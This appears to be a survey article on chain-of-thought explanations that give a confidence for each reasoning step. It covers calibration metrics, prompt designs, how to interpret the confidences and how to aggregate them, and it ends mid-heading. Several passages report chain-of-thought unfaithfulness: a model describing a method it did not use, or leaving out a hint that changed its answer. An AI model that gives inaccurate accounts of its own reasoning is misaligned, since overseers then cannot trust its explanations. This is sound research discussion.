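# Chain-of-thought explanations with a stated confidence for each step

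## Background: written reasoning, stated confidence and how confidence is judged

In a chain-of-thought explanation with step confidences, a language model sets out its answer as a series of reasoning steps, each followed by a number for how likely that step is to be right. The format joins two older lines of research. One concerns the reasoning that language models write on the way to an answer, and whether people may read it as an explanation. The other concerns how to obtain a system's probability of being right, and how to check that probability against its record of right and wrong answers.

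### Chains of thought as explanations

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the term its current sense. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate reasoning steps, in natural language, that lead to the final output. They put a few worked examples into the prompt, the text that a model receives. One test question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when the examples included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. With eight such examples, PaLM 540B, a Google model, achieved the best result at the time on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

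Models no longer need examples to write out their reasoning in steps. An instruction to think step by step is enough, and many models do it unasked because their training rewarded it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, the model replies in six steps: the perimeter is the sum of the sides; the third side is missing; Pythagoras' theorem will give it; c² = 25 + 144 = 169; c = 13 cm; 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. Each step, as the term is used here, is a single claim or inference that can be right or wrong.

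People take a chain of thought for an explanation of the answer partly because it looks like the working that a pupil shows a teacher, and a reader can check it line by line. A better reason is that the written steps are part of the input from which the model produces its answer, since a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and each token depends on the text before it. To test whether this matters, Wei and colleagues moved the chain of thought to after the answer, and accuracy fell back to about the level of plain prompting. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the process to a person thinking out loud, whose spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. The steps are also readable sentences, which avoids some of the problems of methods that probe a model's internals.

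Still, an answer can depend on the chain as a whole even if some sentences in it don't contribute in the way they appear to. Wei and colleagues wrote that a chain of thought suggests how the model might have reached its answer, and left a full account of the computation as an open question. Later users have often been less careful. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought, dated from April 2024 to June 2025, and used GPT-4o to sort them by what they claimed. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or a safety argument relied on the chain being a true account of the model's computation. Among the 35 medical papers, the share was 40%. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from a language model's sorting of excerpts, but the assumption is plainly common.

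### Where a confidence comes from

A confidence is a number between 0 and 1, or the equivalent percentage, that gives the probability that an output is right. There are four ways to get one. *Verbalized confidence* is a number or phrase that the model writes, like the 85% in "3, 85%", an answer to a word problem in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* by Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023). A second method uses the model's token probabilities, if they are available, for instance by averaging them over the words of the answer. A third is to ask the same question several times and take the share of replies that agree with the answer, so that four matches out of five give 0.8. The fourth is to train a separate scorer to predict whether the model is right, as in the 2022 work by Mielke and colleagues that Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*.

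The boundaries are not sharp because, as Ulmer and colleagues point out, a model may put into words an estimate that some other method produced. Readers therefore cannot tell from a number in the text how it was produced. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence stated before reasoning from confidence stated afterwards. Before reasoning, the stated confidence can depend only on the question, and it should be judged against the share of attempts at that question that succeed. After reasoning, it can also depend on the chain and the answer, and it should be judged against whether that particular attempt succeeded. Confidence stated after a step can likewise depend on the text of that step.

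### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model has produced *n* outputs, which may be whole answers or single steps. Output *i* has a confidence $c_i$ and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Confidence is *calibrated* when it agrees with how often the outputs are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate this with 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8: about 80 of them should be correct. In symbols, for every value *p* between 0 and 1,

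$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p.$$

No finite sample can settle whether this holds at every *p*. In practice researchers sort the outputs by confidence into *M* bins, $B_1, \dots, B_M$, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the mean confidence in each bin, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$, with the share of right outputs in it, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

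$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Zero is best.

*Discrimination* is a matter of order only: do right outputs have higher confidence than wrong ones? The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of right outputs above a threshold against the share of wrong outputs above it, as the threshold moves. The area has a simpler reading, as the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With $n_+$ right outputs, whose confidences are $c_i^+$, and $n_-$ wrong ones, whose confidences are $c_j^-$,

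$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}(c_i^+ > c_j^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(c_i^+ = c_j^-)\Bigr].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The half point for ties matters because language models often state round numbers, which makes ties frequent. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) prints the formula with only the strict inequality, which would give a constant confidence a score of 0 instead of 0.5.

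The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

It reflects both properties. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) notes that it splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. The refinement part measures how mixed the outcomes are among outputs with the same confidence.

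Neither calibration nor discrimination implies the other, as a constructed example shows. It has ten answers, eight of them right, and two ways of assigning confidence.

| Confidence assigned | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.160 |
| 0.95 to each right answer, 0.90 to each wrong one | 0.22 | 1 | 0.164 |

The constant 0.80 is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the two errors. The values 0.95 and 0.90 separate the correct answers from the errors, but every answer given 0.90 is wrong. The Brier scores are nearly equal, though the constant's 0.160 is all refinement and the pair's 0.164 is all miscalibration. (ECE also depends on the bins. The pair's ECE would be 0.14 if both values fell into the same bin.) Miscalibration is the less serious defect because it can be repaired. Guo and colleagues describe ways of remapping confidences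 using held-out answers, and a remapping could turn 0.90 into something near 0. No such remapping can help a constant, because it holds no information about which answers are wrong.

Xiong and colleagues reported almost exactly this case in 2023. They asked GPT-4 to work through GSM8K step by step and then state its confidence in each answer. It got 93.6% of the problems right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. All the outputs therefore fall into the top bin, and the ECE is 1 − 0.936 = 0.064, which looks excellent. But because the confidence was the same for right and wrong answers, it could not separate them, and the AUROC is 0.5 by the formula above. On the same problems, with a plain prompt that forbade any explanation, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.31 and an AUROC of 0.81. Someone who chose between the prompts by ECE would pick the step-by-step version and lose the ability to use confidence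 to spot errors. Xiong and colleagues attribute such drops in ECE to accuracy rising towards confidences that were already high. A model that always states 100% confidence therefore gets a lower ECE as its accuracy improves.

The gap between the two measures persists in models newer than GPT-4. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibration, which lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC.

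A confidence score can do well on both measures and still mislead. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a simulation with 100,000 questions and ten answers to each, in which one of the confidence scores depended only on the difficulty of the question. That score had a perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83, but it was the same for all ten answers to a question, so it could not help anyone choose between them. Step confidences could have the same problem. If they were low for every step of a hard problem and high for every step of an easy one, they could score well over a whole dataset without ever showing which step was faulty.

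### Plausible, faithful and correct

An explanation is *plausible* if it seems logical and coherent to a reader. Plausibility is the easiest property for a language model to achieve, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that demand for user-friendly systems increases it, perhaps at the expense of faithfulness.

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues break this down into four conditions. Causal relevance requires each step to affect the answer, so a step fails if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. Causal dependence requires the conclusion to rest on the written reasoning. Suppose the triangle prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning this line, in which case the written reasoning did not decide the answer. Completeness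 requires the explanation to disclose all the critical causes, and soundness requires it to meet the standards of good reasoning. Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but they also grant that soundness is not strictly required, because an explanation can accurately describe a model's bad reasoning. It is therefore clearer to count soundness under correctness than under faithfulness.

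Researchers disagree about how complete an explanation must be to count as faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) treats explanations as compressed accounts that cannot name every influence, and argues that some apparent unfaithfulness is only incompleteness. Barez and colleagues agree that a chain of thought need not report every internal computation, so the dispute is over which omissions are harmless. A hint that changed the answer is hard to dismiss as a detail lost in compression. Nobody can observe the underlying process directly, so researchers must use indirect tests of faithfulness.

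An explanation is *correct* if its steps are true and follow from one another. Correct steps need not be faithful. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined a calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, but when asked for its method, it described the schoolbook procedure of adding digits and carrying. That procedure is valid but poorly describes what the model did. Conversely, a model that makes an arithmetic mistake and bases its answer on it may write a faithful chain with a false step. The measures in the previous section assess only correctness, because the outcomes $y_i$ record only whether an output is right. Step confidences could have an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 1 even if the explanation had little to do with how the model reached its answer.

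A correct answer also does not guarantee correct steps. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought from LaMDA 137B, another Google model, that had reached the right answer on GSM8K, and found that two had done so by coincidence. Of 50 chains that ended in a wrong answer, 46% were almost right, with only a minor fault such as a calculation error or one missing step. The rest had major errors of understanding or coherence.

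A single confidence in the final answer does not show which steps in the reasoning are weak. A confidence for each step might, and a reader could then go straight to the steps that need checking.

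## How steps and their confidences are elicited, and what the numbers mean

Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, define a chain-of-thought explanation with step confidences as a sequence of pairs:

$$(S_1, c_1) \rightarrow (S_2, c_2) \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow (S_n, c_n).$$

Here $S_i$ is the text of step *i*, and $c_i$ is the model's stated confidence in that step, a number between 0 and 1. The workshop version by Tanneru and colleagues (2023) has the same sequence but calls $c_i$ the model's confidence. In 2024 they added the word "verbalized", which excludes numbers that come from token probabilities or repeated sampling.

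Their wider aim was a function that maps a whole explanation to one score between 0 and 1. They call it an uncertainty function, although a high score means high confidence. They give no formula for computing that score from the $c_i$. The definition also doesn't specify which event $c_i$ is the probability of. That depends on how the prompt is worded. The numbers also vary with when the model is asked, what scale is used, and how the reasoning is divided into steps.

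### Two prompts for step confidences

Tanneru and colleagues begin their prompt with an instruction to analyse the question step by step and to assign a confidence level to each step and to the final answer. In the output template that follows, each step has a numbered line with slots for the reasoning and a percentage, and the model may use as many steps as it needs. The last line has slots for the answer and an "overall confidence" from 0 to 100. In a note, they then define confidence as "the degree of certainty you have about your reasoning" and explain that 80% means being 80% certain that the reasoning is correct. The prompt ends with an instruction to write nothing outside the template.

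The worked example is a word problem in which Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven, and the task is to find how many Steven has.

| Part of the reply | Content | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Jake has 11 fewer peaches than Steven | 100% |
| Step 2 | Jake has 17 peaches | 100% |
| Step 3 | Steven therefore has 17 + 11 = 28 peaches | 100% |
| Final answer | 28 | 100% |

Steps 1 and 2 only restate the question. The model could miscopy something there, but it does no reasoning until step 3, which requires recognizing that "fewer" calls for addition and then adding correctly. So a reader can learn almost nothing about the reasoning from two of the three step confidences.

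The overall confidence is ambiguous. Its place beside the answer suggests answer confidence, while the note about "your reasoning" suggests explanation confidence. Tanneru and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in a companion prompt, which has the model explain an answer by giving every word of the question an importance score. There the note ties the overall confidence to the importance scores, so it is plainly a confidence in the explanation. (In the example, the model gives 60% of the importance to "peaches" and none to either number, and states 100% confidence in that explanation.)

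The wording also varies within the paper. In other experiments, Tanneru and colleagues compared explanations across paraphrased questions or repeated samples, and the step-by-step prompts printed for those define confidence as certainty about "your answer". One general template requests a confidence for each step but has no slot for it. These differences probably did little harm in experiments that scored agreement between explanations, but anyone who reuses the prompts should check which version they have.

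Xiong and colleagues had already published a similar prompt, called Multi-Step. It tells the model to break the problem down into *K* steps, give its confidence in each, and then derive an answer and a confidence in that answer. Each step has a slot for the confidence "that this step is correct", which is more exact than "Your confidence here" in the peaches prompt. But Xiong and colleagues also attached a note to all their prompts that defines confidence as how likely the model thinks its *answer* is to be true. For each step, a model would therefore report its confidence in the step if it followed the slot, but its confidence in the answer if it followed the note.

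Tanneru and colleagues wanted to use the step confidences to judge how far to trust an explanation, while Xiong and colleagues multiplied them, aiming for a better estimate of confidence in the answer. Xiong and colleagues also hoped that rating each step would help the model notice its mistakes.

Later researchers have reused the Multi-Step prompt without resolving the ambiguity. *Mind the Generation Process* (2025) reprints it as a baseline, with both the slot and the note. The paper's own method, FineCE, gives the model a question and some steps, followed by the request "Please give your confidence", which does not specify what the confidence should be in.

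### When to ask for the number

In both prompts the model writes each number straight after its step, so the number becomes context for every later step. The model draws its next step from

$$P(S_{i+1} \mid Q, S_1, c_1, \dots, S_i, c_i),$$

where *Q* is the question. Without the numbers it would draw the step from $P(S_{i+1} \mid Q, S_1, \dots, S_i)$. The request for confidences can therefore change the explanation itself. A stated 60% might lead the model to recheck a step, and a run of 100s might make another 100 more likely whatever the next step contains.

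Xiong and colleagues counted on this kind of influence, but other researchers design their prompts to prevent it. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) asks the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100 only after it has completed its reasoning and answer, so that the score cannot affect either.

Percentages that comment on a model's reasoning might change how that reasoning continues, since even irrelevant text can. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) studied reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought, or trace, before they reply. They took nearly finished traces on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, removed the last 64 tokens and had the open model Qwen3-32B write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the prompt contained only the problem, 26% when 128 tokens of irrelevant text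 came before the problem, and 46% when about 16,000 tokens did. But a few percentages add far less text than 16,000 tokens, and the experiment did not test them.

Alternatively, one can let the model finish the chain and then ask for its confidence in each numbered step. The steps are then the ones it would have written anyway, and each confidence can take the whole chain into account. An inline $c_2$ depends only on the text up to step 2, so it stays the same if step 5 reveals a contradiction, whereas a model that rates all the steps at the end can lower its confidence in step 2. The two confidences can differ without being inconsistent. Finlay and colleagues treat the gap between a confidence stated before reasoning and one stated afterwards as useful in itself, because it records how far the reasoning changed the model's estimate.

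A researcher who asks afterwards must also decide what the model gets to see. The existing methods concern answers, but each could apply to steps:

- Xiong and colleagues use a separate chat session, in a method they call Self-Probing. The model sees the question and a possible answer, without the chain that led to it, and rates the answer after some brief reasoning. Their rationale is that people find errors in others' work more easily than in their own.
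- *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also has the model see the question and its earlier answer, but labels the answer as the model's own and forbids any reasoning before the rating.
- *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) describes a method by Yoon and colleagues that keeps the whole trace. A new turn of the conversation contains the trace and the answer, and a short phrase nudges the model to choose a confidence label as if it were continuing its own thoughts.

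When a model is asked in a fresh session for its confidence in a step, it must still see at least part of the chain, because a step such as "so the total is 28" makes no sense without the steps before it. The model therefore also sees any reasoning that led to a mistake in that step.

Researchers can also interrupt an unfinished chain. Rodionov and colleagues cut off the last 64 tokens of a trace and inserted a passage into the reasoning instead of sending a new message. In the passage, written in the model's own voice, the model stops to estimate its confidence in its partial solution and chooses one of ten labelled classes. This method gives a confidence at any point without changing the explanation the user receives, because a researcher can discard the interrupted copy and let the original continue.

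Interrupting the reasoning also let Rodionov and colleagues keep it fixed while changing the text around it. With only the problem in the prompt, Qwen3-32B chose the top confidence class, "Almost certain", for 62.0% of the traces. When they put about 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before the problem, it chose that class for 90.4% of the same traces. At the halfway point of each trace, the shares were 38.0% without the plays and 57.8% with them. The stated confidence therefore depends partly on text that is irrelevant to whether the reasoning is right. A user who asks for step confidences late in a long conversation may see higher numbers than one who asks the same question in a new conversation.

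### Percentages, classes and phrases

Percentages are the most common scale, but there are several others. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* includes versions of one prompt that elicit confidence as a decimal with exactly two places, a single digit from 0 to 9, or one of the words "low", "medium" and "high". Rodionov and colleagues used ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the range from 0 to 1. They took the classes from a 2026 paper by Kumaran and colleagues on how models compute verbal confidence.

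A coarse scale limits how much information a stated confidence can give. With three levels, most pairs of steps will tie, and anyone computing a calibration error must first decide what probability "medium" stands for. The ten-class scale gives each class a range, but the top class includes both 0.91 and 0.99, and the difference between them is large for a step in a long chain.

A fine scale offers more distinctions, but the model may not use them. When Rodionov and colleagues repeated their experiment with scores from 0 to 99, Qwen3-32B typically chose between 98 and 99, just as it had typically chosen between the top two classes. The two pairs of options were not equivalent, however. With only the problem in the prompt, the model gave 85.9% of the traces a 99, whereas it had called 62.0% "Almost certain". Adding Shakespeare to the prompt raised the share of 99s by 4.5 percentage points,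 to 90.4%, compared with a rise of 28.4 points in the share called "Almost certain". The effect had the same direction on both scales, but it would have looked small on the numeric scale alone.

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses a prompt meant to produce more varied numbers. The prompt asks for a fine-grained score, gives 87, 23, 64 and 91 as examples, and tells the model that small changes in the reasoning should produce small changes in the score. It also explains what each part of the scale means, such as 0% for a fatal flaw. Such instructions can spread the numbers out, but a wider spread helps only if correct steps get higher numbers than wrong ones.

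Phrases such as "very likely" are how people usually express doubt, and a model can work them into the sentence that states the step. The difficulty is to say what they mean. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected 115 such phrases from studies in psychology and decision science, with an average of 336 human ratings behind each value. They then gave language models the list to use while reasoning step by step, and fitted a separate value to each phrase from how often the answers that contained it were right. For GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of science questions, some of the values were far apart:

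| Phrase | Value from human ratings | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

The fitted values run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests that they were rescaled, so 0.355 may not mean that 35.5% of such answers were right. Duan and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimates for rare phrases are unstable. But rescaling would not explain why the order differs from people's own ranking. People rank "very likely" well above "I think", and the fitted values reverse them. A reader who takes the phrases at face value could therefore trust the wrong steps. Duan and colleagues also average all the phrases in a response and compare the result with whether the answer was correct, so a phrase that hedges one step is treated as evidence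 about the whole response.

### Where a step ends

With the prompts used by Tanneru et al. and Xiong et al., the model decides how to divide its reasoning into steps, and therefore how many confidences to give. It could have solved the peaches problem in one line, with one confidence instead of three, or in five lines with the addition spelled out. The reasoning would be the same, but there would be a different number of confidences to judge and combine.

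Restated premises show how much this can matter. Take a constructed set of 100 explanations like the peaches one, each with two restatements, which are always right, and one inference, which is wrong in 20 of them. Suppose that the model gives 100% to every restatement and 90% to every inference. There are 280 right steps and 20 wrong ones, and the AUROC is

$$\frac{200 \times 1 + 80 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{280} \approx 0.86.$$

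The model appears good at finding errors only because it gives copied steps higher confidence than inferences. All the errors are among the inferences, where it gives every step the same confidence, so the AUROC there is 0.5.

It is better to keep the restatements in the explanation and report the results for inferences separately. Models sometimes misread questions, and a misreading is easiest to see in a restatement.

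Someone other than the model can also divide the reasoning into steps, for instance by treating each sentence as a step. Rodionov and colleagues did this for a different purpose, sorting the sentences of long traces into seven types, following a scheme by Venhoff and colleagues: setting up the problem, planning, recalling facts, computing, consolidating results, managing uncertainty and stating the final answer. Only some of these, such as computations and recalled facts, are steps in the sense of claims or inferences that can be right or wrong. A plan to try small cases first may be unwise, but it is neither true nor false, so a percentage beside it has no clear meaning.

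Stating a confidence for each step works less well for long traces than for short worked solutions. In 500 traces on MATH-500, Rodionov and colleagues counted 110,867 transitions between sentences, or about 220 per trace. Few readers would look through that many confidences. Much of the text is also checking. Qwen3-32B's traces averaged 3,421 tokens, with the first candidate answer after 797, so about three quarters of the trace came after that answer.

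While checking its work, a model may withdraw an earlier step. Suppose it writes "so *x* = 4", finds that 4 breaks one of the conditions, and then shows that *x* = 5. A grader who goes through the trace line by line would mark "*x* = 4" as wrong and a high confidence beside it as overconfidence, even though the model has corrected the error and its final argument may be sound. If the grader skips withdrawn steps, somebody has to decide which steps those are, and models don't always mark them.

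One way round this is to ask for step confidences only in the explanation that the model writes for the user after the trace. That explanation can be short and numbered, as in the peaches example. But by the time the model writes its first visible step, the whole trace is in its context, often with the answer. The confidence beside that step is therefore stated after the reasoning, even if it looks like an early estimate. The visible steps also describe reasoning that happened in the trace, so it matters more whether they are faithful to it.

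Some providers show users only a summary of the trace. One line of the summary may condense dozens of sentences, including some that the model withdrew. A confidence beside that line could apply to the original claims or to the summary of them, and a reader who cannot see the trace cannot tell which.

### Three readings of a step confidence

Even with a fixed division into steps, "100%" beside step 3 can mean several things. Let $V_i$ be 1 if step *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong, let *A* be 1 if the final answer is right, and let $H_i$ stand for the question and the first *i* steps. The *conditional* reading takes the number as the probability that the step is right given that all the earlier ones are:

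$$c_i = \Pr(V_i = 1 \mid V_1 = \dots = V_{i-1} = 1,\ H_i).$$

The *standalone* reading takes it as the probability that the step is right, full stop:

$$c_i = \Pr(V_i = 1 \mid H_i).$$

The *outcome* reading takes it as the probability that the final answer will be right, given the chain so far:

$$c_i = \Pr(A = 1 \mid H_i).$$

These formulas apply to a number stated at step *i*. If the model rates its steps after finishing the chain, the whole chain replaces $H_i$.

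Suppose a chain has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being right if all the earlier steps are right. A single error makes every later step and the answer wrong, and nothing in the text reveals whether an error has occurred. Perfect conditional confidences would be 95% at every step. Perfect standalone confidences would fall from 95% at step 1 to 60% at step 10, because $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. Perfect outcome confidences would be 60% at every step. A model could therefore be correct in writing either 95% or 60% beside step 10, depending on which kind of confidence it was reporting.

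Outcome confidences also have a property that the other two lack. They should move when a step brings good or bad news, but a calibrated forecaster cannot expect in advance to become more confident. Averaged over the ways in which the chain might continue, the next value equals the present one:

$$\mathbb{E}[c_{i+1} \mid H_i] = c_i.$$

If a model's outcome confidences climb steadily from 60% to 100% on average over many chains, some of them must be miscalibrated.

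The peaches prompt is ambiguous among these readings. "Certain that your reasoning is correct" might refer to the step, since the slot for the step is labelled "Your reasoning here". Even then, both the conditional and the standalone reading are possible, because the prompt does not specify whether to take earlier steps for granted. The phrase might also refer to the reasoning as a whole, which is close to the outcome reading because a model that is sure of its whole reasoning is sure of its answer. It could even mean that everything written so far is right, which is a fourth quantity. The example does not resolve the ambiguity, because the problem is so easy that a good model would be near 100% on every reading.

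Other prompts are more definite. In the Multi-Step prompt, the slot for the confidence "that this step is correct" rules out the outcome reading, but the note about the answer makes that reading possible again. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* explicitly uses the outcome reading. The model has to predict whether the conclusion reached from a partial chain will pass a strict verifier. But the prompt also lists "incomplete" reasoning among the reasons for a low score, and a partial chain is incomplete by definition. A sound first step could therefore get a low score because it comes first, and confidence would then rise with length even if the chance of a right answer had not changed. The obvious wording for the conditional reading is to ask how likely a step is to be right if all the earlier steps are, but nobody seems to have used it.

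Even with a clearer prompt, the model's numbers may not have the intended meaning. The only way to check is to compare them with outcomes, and each interpretation of the numbers needs its own ground-truth labels. Suppose a model misreads the peaches problem and writes that Steven has 11 fewer peaches than Jake, that Jake has 17, and that Steven therefore has 17 − 11 = 6.

| Step | Follows from the question and earlier steps? | True? | Final answer right? |
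|---|---|---|---|
| Steven has 11 fewer peaches than Jake | No | No | No |
| Jake has 17 peaches | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steven has 17 − 11 = 6 peaches | Yes | No | No |

To check conditional confidences, graders judge each step given the steps before it, so a correct subtraction from a misread premise counts as right. Strictly, the formula covers only chains with no earlier error, so a grader could instead stop at the first mistake. For standalone confidences, graders must judge whether every step is true. For outcome confidences, they need only check the final answer, but a better estimate comes from having the model complete the chain several times from step *i* and taking the share of right answers.

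Answer labels are by far the easiest to collect, which affects what researchers can measure. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model states a confidence for each claim, but only the final outcome has a label, so the claim confidences must be combined into a single score to compare with that label. A good match between the two does not show that the individual confidences are right, and the paper notes that they are often too high. Tanneru and colleagues did not grade individual steps, so they did not have to decide what a step's confidence means.

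Answer labels are also a poor substitute for step labels. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (2025), which covers dialogue and reasoning with tools, found that scoring each step exposed cases where faulty reasoning led to a right answer. In such cases, readers need to see low confidence in the faulty step, but scoring that confidence against the answer label would count it as an error.

Whether a model looks well calibrated can depend on how its steps are labeled. In the earlier example of ten-step chains, a model that writes 95% beside every step has an expected calibration error of 0 if each step is labeled by whether it follows from the earlier ones. The error is about 0.19 if each step is labeled by whether it is true, since 76% of the steps are true on average, and 0.35 if each step is labeled by whether the final answer is correct.

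## Combining step confidences into one score

A reader who sees a percentage beside every step still has to decide how far to trust the whole explanation. Tanneru and colleagues asked the model for an overall number and gave no formula for computing one. Other researchers have computed the score from the step confidences with a formula called an aggregation rule. The rule is usually the product, the minimum, an average or the last value, but it can also be learned from data.

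How to combine the step confidences depends on which probability the score is meant to represent. For an explanation, the natural choice is the probability that every step is right. The probability that the final answer is right can differ, because the answer can be right even if a step is wrong.

### The product

Xiong and colleagues multiply the numbers that their Multi-Step prompt elicits:

$$C = \prod_{i=1}^{n} c_i.$$

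The chain rule of probability shows when this is exact. As before, let $V_i$ be 1 if step *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$\Pr(V_1 = \dots = V_n = 1) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(V_i = 1 \mid V_1 = \dots = V_{i-1} = 1).$$

Each factor on the right is a conditional confidence, the probability that a step is right if all the earlier ones are. If the model's stated confidences are conditional in this way and accurate, their product is the probability that the whole explanation is right, even if the steps depend on one another.

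Multiplying standalone confidences can give the wrong probability that every step is right. Suppose step 1 is right with probability 0.9, and step 2 is right with probability 0.9 if step 1 is right and 0.1 if it is not. Step 2 is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and both steps are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A model that states standalone confidences writes 0.9 and 0.82, and their product is only 0.738. This is too low because it counts the doubt about step 1 twice, once in the 0.9 and again in the 0.82.

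The error can be very large in longer chains. In the earlier ten-step example, the chance that all the steps are right is 60%, but multiplying the standalone confidences gives about 6%.

The chain rule holds if every factor takes account of the same text, as it does when the model rates all the steps at the end. If the model instead states each confidence as it writes the step, the product may stay high even when a later step exposes a mistake.

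When a scorer is trained on labelled steps, the labels largely determine which kind of probability it outputs. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a *process reward model*, a separate model that scores each step of a solution. They define a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, and compute it by multiplying the step scores. They trained the scorer on labels only up to the first mistake in each solution, so it learned from steps whose predecessors were all acceptable. Its outputs should therefore be close to conditional confidences, which are the ones to multiply.

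Other step labels would call for a different rule. A grading prompt in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instructs the grader to mark a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier wrong step, even if it adds no new error. Scores that predict those labels are standalone confidences, and multiplying them would count one mistake several times. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) also uses the product. It defines each factor as the probability that a step is free of error given the question and the text so far, but doesn't specify whether the earlier steps are assumed to be correct. The prompts for verbalized confidence don't specify this either, so anyone who multiplies the stated numbers is assuming that each is conditional on the earlier steps being correct.

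### Bounds for standalone confidences

Standalone confidences alone do not fix the probability that every step is right, because they contain no information about how the errors go together. They do confine it to a range. Every step can be right only if the most doubtful one is, so the probability cannot exceed the smallest $c_i$. For the other end, the chance that at least one step is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances of error, $\sum (1 - c_i)$. Together these give the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

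$$\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i - n + 1\Bigr) \;\le\; \Pr(V_1 = \dots = V_n = 1) \;\le\; \min_i c_i.$$

A hypothetical explanation has five steps with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.99, 0.60 and 0.95. The chances of error are 0.05, 0.10, 0.01, 0.40 and 0.05, which add up to 0.61. The probability that all five steps are right is therefore between 0.39 and 0.60. It is 0.39 if no two errors occur in the same explanation, and 0.60 if the fourth step is wrong whenever any other step is. If errors are independent, it is the product of the confidences, 0.482.

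The philosopher Ernest Adams proved a closely related result about arguments in general. He defined a statement's uncertainty as one minus its probability, and showed that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. The reasoning is the same as for the lower bound, since the conclusion of a valid argument can be false only when some premise is false. So if the five steps together guarantee the answer, the answer's uncertainty is at most 0.61 and its probability is at least 0.39. The upper bound does not apply to the conclusion, because a true conclusion can follow from a false premise.

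Adams's result also explains why a long argument from nearly certain premises can have a doubtful conclusion. With twenty steps at 0.95 each, the uncertainties add up to 1, so the lower bound on the conclusion's probability is 0.

Real errors can be far from independent. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* tests a model on CoQA, a set of conversations in which each question counts as a step. The model answered 81.2% of the questions correctly and made no errors in 16.1% of the conversations. If errors were independent, a conversation of average length (13.5 questions) would be error-free with probability $0.812^{13.5}$, or about 6%. The observed rate is well over twice that. Differences in length probably account for part of the gap, since a short conversation is easier to finish without a mistake. The rest would mean that errors were concentrated in some conversations, as expected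 when later questions build on earlier answers.

### The minimum

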